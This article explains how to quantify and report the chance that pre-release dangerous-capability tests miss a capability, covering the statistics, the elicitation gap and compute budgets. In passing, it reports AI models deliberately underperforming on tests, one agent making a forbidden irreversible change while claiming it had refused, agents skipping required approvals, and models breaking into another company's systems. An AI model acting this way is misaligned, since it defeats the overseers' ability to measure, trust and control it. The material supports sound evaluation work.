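# How to report the chance that a pre-release test misses a dangerous AI capability

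## What it means for a test to miss a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability test is an experiment that a developer runs on an AI model, usually before release, to find out whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. Standard examples are giving substantial help with a biological weapon and attacking well-defended computer networks. Testers give the model tasks, often with tools and computing time, and score its answers. Many tasks are safe substitutes for the real thing, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting or a mock network with planted weaknesses. Developers also compare how far volunteers get with and without the model, and ask specialists to probe the model by hand. A test produces a false alarm when it indicates a capability the model lacks, and a miss when it fails to detect a capability the model has.

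Nearly all capabilities come in degrees. A model may explain textbook virology well and still be of little use to somebody who wants to grow a virus. Developers therefore set a capability threshold, the level at which they or a law would require stronger safeguards or forbid release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that most of the policies set thresholds and compare them with test results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the threshold as the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor matters because a state laboratory already has staff, money and equipment. A model may therefore make the harm feasible for that laboratory but leave it far out of an amateur's reach.

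Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 defines two thresholds of this kind. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold, "CB-2", if it could replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

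### From a clear result to a release

A clear result is a test outcome that the developer interprets as "the model is below the threshold". Such a result strongly affects the release decision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This conclusion about what the model can do is inferred from what the assessment found, and a miss is a case in which the inference is wrong.

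A positive finding leads to much more work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on deployment, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI is revising the framework. In that breach, OpenAI's own models broke into another AI company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company places at Critical. OpenAI had earlier written only that Astra might reach that level, and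 this suspicion led it to run further evaluations before it decided. A model whose tests find no dangerous capability may never get further evaluations.

The damage a miss could do depends on how much the release relies on the test having found no dangerous capability. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it did and applies protections such as real-time screening of conversations and security against theft of the model. Because those protections don't depend on the test ruling out the capability, a miss on CB-1 could do little damage. Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. If Opus 5 does cross it, the protections in place would be weaker than Anthropic believes such a model needs.

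### Three probabilities

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparable models, 100 of which have a certain dangerous capability. The prior probability, the chance before any test that a given model has the capability, is then 10%. The developer runs the same test on every model. The test finds the capability in 69 of the 100 models that have it and misses it in 31. It raises a false alarm on 90 of the other 900 and clears the remaining 810. These numbers are invented. A real evaluation team would have to work out its test's miss rate (here 31%) from estimates of the separate ways the test can fail.

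The **miss probability** is the chance that the test gives a clear result if the model has the capability. Here it is 31 out of 100, or 31%.

The **joint probability** is the chance that a model has the capability and the test misses it. Here it is 31 out of 1,000, or 3.1%.

The **residual probability** is the chance that a model cleared by the test has the capability. The test cleared 31 + 810 = 841 models, and 31 of them have the capability, so the residual probability is 31/841, or about 3.7%.

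Each fraction has the same 31 models in the numerator but a different group in the denominator. An evaluation team judging the quality of the test looks only at models that have the capability. A regulator who wants to know in advance how many of all the models developers submit will be dangerous and missed by the test needs the joint probability. The release decision-maker, meaning the executive, board or committee that decides whether and how to release a model, needs the residual probability because they are considering a single model with a clear result.

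A board that mistakes the 31% for the chance that its cleared model is dangerous overstates the danger more than eightfold and may withhold a safe product. Mistaking the 3.7% for the test's miss rate is worse. The board will believe that the test catches 96 of every 100 dangerous models, when it catches 69, and will then trust the same test on the next model, which may be much more likely to be dangerous.

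Suppose the next generation is generally more capable, and half of the 1,000 models now have the dangerous capability. The developer keeps the same test, which still misses 31% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones.

| | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the capability | 100 | 500 |
| of which missed | 31 | 155 |
| Models without the capability | 900 | 500 |
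| of which cleared | 810 | 450 |
| All cleared models | 841 | 605 |
| Miss probability | 31% | 31% |
| Joint probability | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Residual probability | 3.7% | 25.6% |

The miss probability has stayed where it was. The residual probability has gone from about one in 27 to about one in four, and the joint probability, which was close to it in the first column, now lies ten points below. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

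residual = (prior × miss) / (prior × miss + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

With the first column's figures this is (0.10 × 0.31) / (0.10 × 0.31 + 0.90 × 0.90), which gives the 3.7% again.

A low residual probability therefore does not show that a test is good. A procedure that clears every model has a miss probability of 100%. If one model in 100 has the capability, this procedure leaves a residual probability of 1%, which is simply the prior, yet is well below the 3.7% of the running example. If a developer reports only the residual probability, readers can't tell how much of it comes from testing and how much from what the developer believed beforehand.

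The same distinction matters in a recent dispute over a real clear result. Anthropic concluded that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, does not reach CB-2. The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is unlikely to reach it, a judgement about the residual probability. Its criticisms concern the miss probability. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons; one automated test may have given the model too little compute; and Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of these risks. The reviewers expect the same depth of testing to be inadequate for more powerful models. They can consistently accept the current verdict and distrust the method, because the residual probability can be low even when the miss probability is high.

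### Stating the miss probability in advance

A team can state the miss probability before it runs the test. The calculation assumes that the model has the capability, so the team needs neither a result nor an opinion on whether the model actually has it. The probability depends on the test's design: the number and kind of tasks, the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities, and the outcome the team has agreed to count as clear. The main practical point of Kaur's statistical analysis of safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), is that a laboratory can calculate what a clean result would entitle it to claim before it has one. Kaur cites the precedent of medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators began to require trials with enough patients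 to detect the effect in question and a plan recorded in advance.

Setting the figure in advance also protects it from bias. Once a test has found no dangerous capability, everyone with a stake in the release wants the test to have been sensitive and can easily find reasons to think it was.

The most direct estimate comes from running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and recording how often the test detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the rate. To interpret the rate, readers would also need to know how capable the control was. A model far above the threshold will succeed at most of the tasks and be detected, but one that only just has the capability will fail many of them, and the test may well miss it.

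Kaur's figures illustrate how steep this dependence can be. They use the harm rate, the share of prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, as a stand-in for the level of capability. The test has 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public set, and its result is clear if none of them draws a harmful answer. If the prompts are independent of one another, a model with a harm rate of one in 100 has a 0.99^520 chance of a clear result, or about 0.5%. At a rate of one in 1,000 the chance is 59.4%, and at one in 10,000 it is 94.9%. If a developer reported "a miss probability of 0.5%" for this test, the figure would be correct for the first model but far too low for the other two.

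A report that gives a single figure must therefore state the capability level it refers to. If all 100 capable models in the running example are just above the threshold, the complete statement would be, "If the model is only just able to give this kind of help to this kind of actor, our test has a 31% chance of clearing it." The threshold is a sensible level to use because a test will usually detect stronger models more often. The exception is a model capable enough to recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

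Some developers build a margin into the threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A model that has already reached the critical level should score well above the alert threshold, so the test is less likely to miss it. However, the test will also flag more models that are still well short of the critical level.

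### What a clear result can and cannot establish

Failing to find something is good evidence that it is absent only if the search would probably have found it. The strength of a clear result depends on how likely a model with the capability is to produce one, compared with a model without it. In the running example, these chances are 31% and 90%, so a clear result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by about 2.9 (0.90/0.31), whatever the odds were before. If the test missed 90% of capable models, the two chances would be equal, and the result would not change the odds at all.

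For the same reason, a high detection rate is not enough. Kaur imagines a campaign of expert attacks that extracts harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut those odds by only a third, because it would succeed against most models of either kind.

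Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on what a model can do and never upper bounds. A tester who sees a model complete a task knows for certain that it can do at least that much, they say, but learns little from a failure, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the test drew out the best the model could do. In their example, the language model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

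The argument succeeds against the claim "this model cannot do it, whatever anyone tries". Kaur's analysis also finds that a clean result is little evidence about whether some procedure could produce the harmful output. But a clean result can support a weaker claim, "a serious attempt of this kind would probably have found the capability if the model had it, and did not", and evaluators can calculate how strongly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible where the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then only need to be better than the attackers at eliciting the capability, and may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. They doubt that current evaluations meet that standard.

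Their objection does hold for the inputs. If nobody knows how much ability a test leaves undiscovered, part of the miss probability is a judgement, so the residual probability also rests partly on judgement, however exact the arithmetic. Given the state of the field, there is no reason to hide this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

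An inability claim also applies only to the capability and actors that the testers considered, and to the model and tools as they were at the time. A reassuring result on biological weapons does not rule out a danger that nobody thought to test, and a finding about amateurs does not carry over to a state programme. Google's framework provides for a new assessment when a later version gains abilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations after release, because no pre-release test can cover every scenario.

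## Misses caused by too few trials

A model with a dangerous capability rarely succeeds at every attempt. It may break into a mock network only once in fifty tries. Testers who make ten tries will probably see ten failures, and may clear the model. Bad luck alone can cause such a miss, even if the tasks are well chosen and the model performs as well as it can. The chance of a miss from this cause is the easiest to calculate in advance, and a team can reduce it by running more trials.

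### The chance of seeing nothing

A trial is one attempt by the model at one task, ending in success or failure. Let p be the chance that a trial succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one is no help in predicting another, the chance that two trials both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n trials, the formula is:

chance of no success = (1 − p)^n

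Suppose a team sets the capability threshold at success in 1% of trials and clears any model that fails all 299 trials it runs. A model exactly at the threshold has a 0.99^299, or about 5%, chance of being cleared. Kaur's figure of about 59% for 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1% comes from the same formula.

A team can also start from the highest miss probability it will accept, φ, and solve for the number of trials:

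n = ln(φ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For φ = 5%, this gives 299 trials at p = 1% and 2,995 at p = 0.1%. Lowering φ to 1% at p = 0.1% raises the number to 4,603. A capability that shows up a tenth as often therefore takes about ten times as many trials, but cutting the miss probability from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more.

A success rate of 0.1% can matter because attackers can also try repeatedly. By the same formula, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeating an attempt is easy when the attacker can see at once whether it worked, as with an attack on software, but hard when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The success rate a team should worry about therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

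### The highest rate that a clean run leaves open

To find which success rates are still plausible after a clean run, meaning n trials without a success, a team usually calculates the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. It treats any higher rate as ruled out "at 95% confidence". Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

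For 520 trials, the rule of three and the exact formula both give a bound of about 0.57%, or one success in 174 trials. The rule of three is inaccurate for small tests. For five trials, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45.1%.

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers tests with some successes. If a test yields k successes, the upper bound is the success rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. In 520 trials, the bound is 0.57% with no successes and about 0.91% with one.

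Kaur traces the zero-success case to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Engineers face the same problem with parts that have never failed. The simplest estimate of such a part's failure rate is zero, but *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier work that found this estimate inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk.

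The upper bound means that a model at 0.57% would pass this test one time in twenty, so it describes the miss probability. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. The team still needs a prior to calculate the residual probability from the miss probability.

The team also can't determine from a clean run how far the rate lies below the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the matching lower bound often stays at zero unless the sample is exceedingly large. A clean run of 520 trials could come from a model that can never succeed or from one that succeeds, on average, once in 200 trials.

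### What existing test sets can certify

Kaur calculated the chance that a model produces no harmful answers in a test, for several harm rates and numbers of independent prompts. The table gives these chances in percent.

| Harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
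| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 60.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

Kaur then compared eight widely used public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the miss probability below 5% at a harm rate of one in 100. None has enough for a harm rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, 12.2% of models would pass the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, and 73.1% would pass a suite with 313 prompts.

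The audit has important limits, most of which Kaur states. Kaur takes the assumed harm rates from sparse published estimates and applies the same rates to every suite, so only the number of prompts is specific to each suite. The suites also measure different things. One measures how often a model refuses 250 harmless prompts, while the largest is a multiple-choice quiz. Several others measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it could carry out a dangerous task. The audit therefore shows what a test of a given size could establish at an assumed rate. It does not rank the suites, and teams should apply the arithmetic to their own capability tests.

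Kaur also looks for the harm rate below which no feasible test could give useful reassurance. Kaur compares an unacceptable model with harm rate p to an acceptable one with half that rate, and requires a clean run to at least halve the odds that the tested model is the unacceptable one. This takes about 1.4/p prompts. If the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts, no test can meet this requirement for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, no matter how varied the prompts are.

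The boundary depends on two choices: what benchmark size counts as feasible and how strong the evidence must be. If a clean run must cut the odds tenfold, for instance because a dangerous release would be very harmful, the boundary rises to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological danger lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured the true rates well. For a danger that may lie below it, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

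Testers can get around the boundary by counting a more common event. Kaur's result holds for a fixed scoring rule, and a stricter scorer that also flags borderline answers will record a higher rate. Similarly, testers of hacking ability could count how often the model completes the first stage of an attack, which will happen more often than a complete break-in. They would need far fewer trials but would have to judge how well success at the first stage predicts a complete break-in.

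Testers can also misjudge the evidence if they clear a model after zero successes and fail it after one. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and testers run 520 prompts. They should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. One harmful answer is fewer than either, and by Kaur's figures it cuts the odds of the higher rate almost sevenfold. Seeing none cuts them almost fourteenfold. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing none cuts the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter, and seeing one raises them by about half. These comparisons concern how often a model does something, not whether it can do it at all.

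### Prompts that count for less than their number

The formula assumes independent trials, but real tests often break this assumption. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others, so ten versions give less information than ten unrelated tasks.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

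design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts, and ρ measures how much more alike results are within a family than between families. At ρ = 0, grouping prompts into families makes no difference. At ρ = 1, every prompt in a family gives the same result, so only the number of families matters. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

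Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the test is equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. With 274 in the formula, a model with a 1% success rate has a 6.4% chance of a clean run, compared with 0.5% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a first approximation and prefers a "beta-binomial" model, which lets the success rate vary between families. The beta-binomial model gives about 2.6% with the same inputs. Under either method, the miss probability is at least five times the 0.5% calculated from the raw number of prompts. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the effective sample size falls to about 29% of the raw number.

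Published reports seldom allow readers to make this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but not the harm rate for individual responses, which are what users receive. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for similar prompts.

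The problem is greatest when a human expert attacks the model. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are all part of the same attempt. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count the hundred messages as a hundred trials.

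By the formula above, a single failed campaign shows only that the success rate of such campaigns is below 95%. To bring the bound under 10%, a team would need 29 failed campaigns. Still, in Kaur's earlier example, where the campaign has a 90% success rate against dangerous models and 10% against acceptable ones, one failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark with a harm rate of one in 1,000. A team can claim this only if it has measured how often the campaign succeeds on models of known ability. It should also check that its operators don't all overlook the same attacks, as five experts with the same training might.

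### Behaviour that appears only in some runs

A model may also do something harmful on one run of a task and behave well on the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often this happens with agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The agents worked on 20 tasks in simulated business software for customer service and IT support. In the most important task, the agent was supposed to stop and wait for a board's approval before changing a system. Khurdi ran nine models a total of 2,128 times, resetting the database before each run. A program compared the database before and after each run and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task.

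Every family of models caused damage on the approval task at least once, but Khurdi found no combination of model and task in which every run caused damage. Across the 13 combinations in the main set that produced damage, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. In a second set of three models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but this is based on only five combinations, fewer than Khurdi's preset minimum of eight.

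The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss that behaviour 84% of the time, and Khurdi calculates that an auditor needs about 18 runs to reduce the chance of a miss to below 5%. The 95% interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the auditor might need as few as 8 runs or as many as 55.

Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be frequent but would happen in only some runs. The study therefore can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary work, and all its results come from one software environment. Damaging a business database is also not a dangerous capability in the way that building a biological weapon is. Tests for dangerous capabilities still face the same risk if they run each task only once, because a single run can miss any behaviour that appears in only some runs.

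A team with a fixed budget has to divide it between more tasks and more runs of each. As a rough guide to the trade-off, Khurdi's data cover 100 combinations of model and task, and the correlation between runs of the same combination was about 0.21. If a capability test had the same correlation, 16 runs of each of 20 tasks, or 320 runs in total, would estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 77 independent trials. A team estimating an average would therefore do better to write more tasks. Repeated runs are worth the money when a few tasks matter greatly, such as a complete attack on a realistic network.

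More runs also don't help detect events that the scorer overlooks. One model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs but wrote that it had refused. Anyone who read only its transcripts would have scored those runs as safe. For the three models kept for confirmation, the environment's own checks recorded 18 of the 20 damaging runs on the approval task as successes, because the checks covered only the parts of the database that the task was about.

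### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

Many teams don't fix the number of trials in advance but test in batches and decide after each one whether to continue. This can raise the miss probability without anyone noticing. Suppose a team plans to run 299 trials and clear the model if none succeeds. If exactly one succeeds, the team extends the test to 473 trials in total and clears the model if there are no more successes. Running 299 trials and allowing no successes would miss a model with a 1% success rate about 5% of the time, as would running 473 and allowing one. But a team that extends the test after one success will miss that model 7.6% of the time, and further extensions would add more.

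A sequential test permits repeated looks at the results because its stopping rule accounts for them. In the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, the team chooses two success rates, one dangerous and one acceptable. After each trial, it calculates how much more likely the results so far are under one rate than under the other, and it stops when this ratio crosses one of two limits fixed in advance. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example from software testing, where a team wants to know whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks or has dropped to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. The sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent still passes 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%.

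Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this approach to dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). Their one-sided test checks only whether the model's success rate is below a stated safety threshold. Testers assume that the rate is at or above the threshold until the results make that implausible, so the usual 5% error limit applies to misses. The sequential version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model truly lacks the capability. They also find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims imply.

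A sequential test can save only so many trials. A model with a 1% success rate has a 13% chance of failing 200 trials in a row, whatever the stopping rule. If the team wants a 5% miss probability at that rate, it needs at least 299 trials to clear a model. A sequential test saves effort compared with larger fixed tests that tolerate some successes.

Testing for several capabilities raises the chance of missing at least one. Suppose a model has just reached the threshold in ten areas, and each test has a 5% chance of a miss. If the tests are independent, the chance of missing at least one area is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten must have a miss probability of 0.5%. If the model succeeds in 1% of trials, the team then needs 528 trials per area instead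 of 299. The Simes correction is less strict because it ranks the results by strength and applies looser limits to the weaker ones.

Whether a developer needs a correction depends on how it will use the results. A developer that chooses safeguards area by area needs one, because a miss in any area leaves that area without protection. If a positive result in any area blocks the release, a model with ten dangerous capabilities would be released only if all ten tests missed, which is very unlikely.

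All these methods assume that testers know which failures to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address failures that nobody has listed. Their procedure puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the team checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. At 95% confidence, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. When an automatic labeller did most of the sorting, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the procedure needed 8,943 in total.

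This is useful for accidents in ordinary use if the test sessions resemble what users will later do or differ from it in a known way. It is less useful against deliberate misuse. An attacker will send requests that hardly ever occur in a sample of normal traffic, so even a limit well below 10% does not rule out failures on those requests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers testers who deliberately look for failures a procedure that remains valid however they choose the next test. The paper recommends a larger budget of test cases where failures are rare or the stakes are high.

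### Detecting a difference between two groups

Some evaluations compare two success rates, for example to test whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor, or whether people do better with a model than without one. These comparisons need many more trials than bounding a single rate does, because chance affects both rates.

According to Kaur, a team needs 299 prompts with no harmful responses to show that one model's harm rate is below 1%, but about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1% rate and one with a 0.5% rate. The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and the miss probability is one minus the power. With 520 prompts per model, the power is 22.6%, so the comparison would miss the difference more than three times in four. The largest of Kaur's eight suites reaches a power of 59.3%.

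An ordinary significance test also makes the opposite assumption to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's, that there is no difference. It limits false alarms to 5% but does not limit misses, so a study that is too small will probably find "no significant difference" even when there is one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human help on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The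 staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

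The experiment was imprecise because precision depends on the number of successes, and only nine participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which about 150 participants would have been enough. They calculated afterwards that the experiment had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If the models had doubled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the experiment would therefore have had about a 64% chance of missing the effect. By a standard approximation, detecting such an effect with 80% power would take more than 300 people in each group. These figures depend on the internet group's success rate, which is based on only five successes.

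Hong and colleagues recovered some information by looking at more common events. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that access helped at all was 85.5%. Participants with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

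This evidence points to a modest benefit, but it is weaker than the main comparison would have been with enough successes. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, and getting further through a procedure is not the same as completing it. A developer could fairly cite the experiment against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices several times more successful at a typical task, but not as proof that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer errors in biology, other developers may build better tools around them, and novices will become more skilled at getting help from them. Of the participants with language models, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

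## Misses caused by weak elicitation or a model that holds back

The participants in Hong and colleagues' experiment who never uploaded an image may have got less help than the models could give. Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. A model may have a dangerous capability and still fail every task because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time, or because it holds back. In either case, more trials under the same conditions will mostly produce more failures.

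Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, a computing budget and extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's best performance and the performance testers obtain. An attacker who elicits better than the testers did, or who spends more, may find a capability that the test missed.

### One model, several scores

Kaur points out that, as well as the model, a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of threat and the way testers sample answers. Testers can get a different rate from the same model by changing any of these.

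The number of attempts has the simplest effect on a test score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its expected score is 10% when testers allow one attempt, but 65% when they allow ten independent attempts and count the task as solved if any succeeds. Anthropic once planned to use the ten-attempt rule for tests of this kind because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

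Prompts and tools determine how the model can work. Some prompts demand an immediate answer, while others let the model reason in steps. A model that can run its own code can use the error messages to correct its mistakes, but without that tool it has to get the code right the first time. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, alters the model slightly, but a handful of examples is rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. A large jump in the score after fine-tuning on so few examples therefore suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

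Two testers can get very different scores from the same model. In early 2025, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 24%, and its predecessor scored 21%. METR had earlier obtained 51% from that same predecessor, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure made the scores not directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer with a danger threshold of 40% would have cleared the predecessor based on Anthropic's score but not on METR's.

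Several small weaknesses in a test can together hide much of what a model can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this with nine features of a test, such as its tools and reasoning settings. If each feature preserves 90% of the model's performance and the losses multiply, the test captures 39% of what the model could do. At 95% per feature, it captures 63%. They caution that real features interact, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

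Readers often can't tell how hard testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that evaluate language models, including reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The audit covers fields such as medicine and law, not developers' pre-release tests, but a board that relies on this literature for reassurance should know about the omission. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote of its own tests of the model's ability to sabotage, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

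### The effect of the computing budget

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may use on a task, to keep the test affordable and the scores comparable. The cap used to matter little, because older models soon got stuck and gained nothing from more tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security firm Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of its tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers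 could afford.

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose these are its chances on each attempt at one particular network, and testers clear the model if it fails ten independent attempts. They would miss the capability 60% of the time with 2 million tokens (0.95^10) and 2.8% of the time with 50 million (0.70^10).

Testers could also reach 2.8% with about 70 short attempts, which would use fewer tokens in total than ten long ones, but only if the model has some chance of success within the short budget. On long tasks it may have none. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so 70 attempts at 2 million tokens each would all have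 failed.

The briefing finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and AISI estimates that a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may be the most dangerous.

AISI also estimated "80% time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times in five. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at tasks that take an expert a full working day, these models would have tested below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

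Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A token cap that was adequate for last year's model can therefore hide a larger share of a new model's ability and raise the miss probability.

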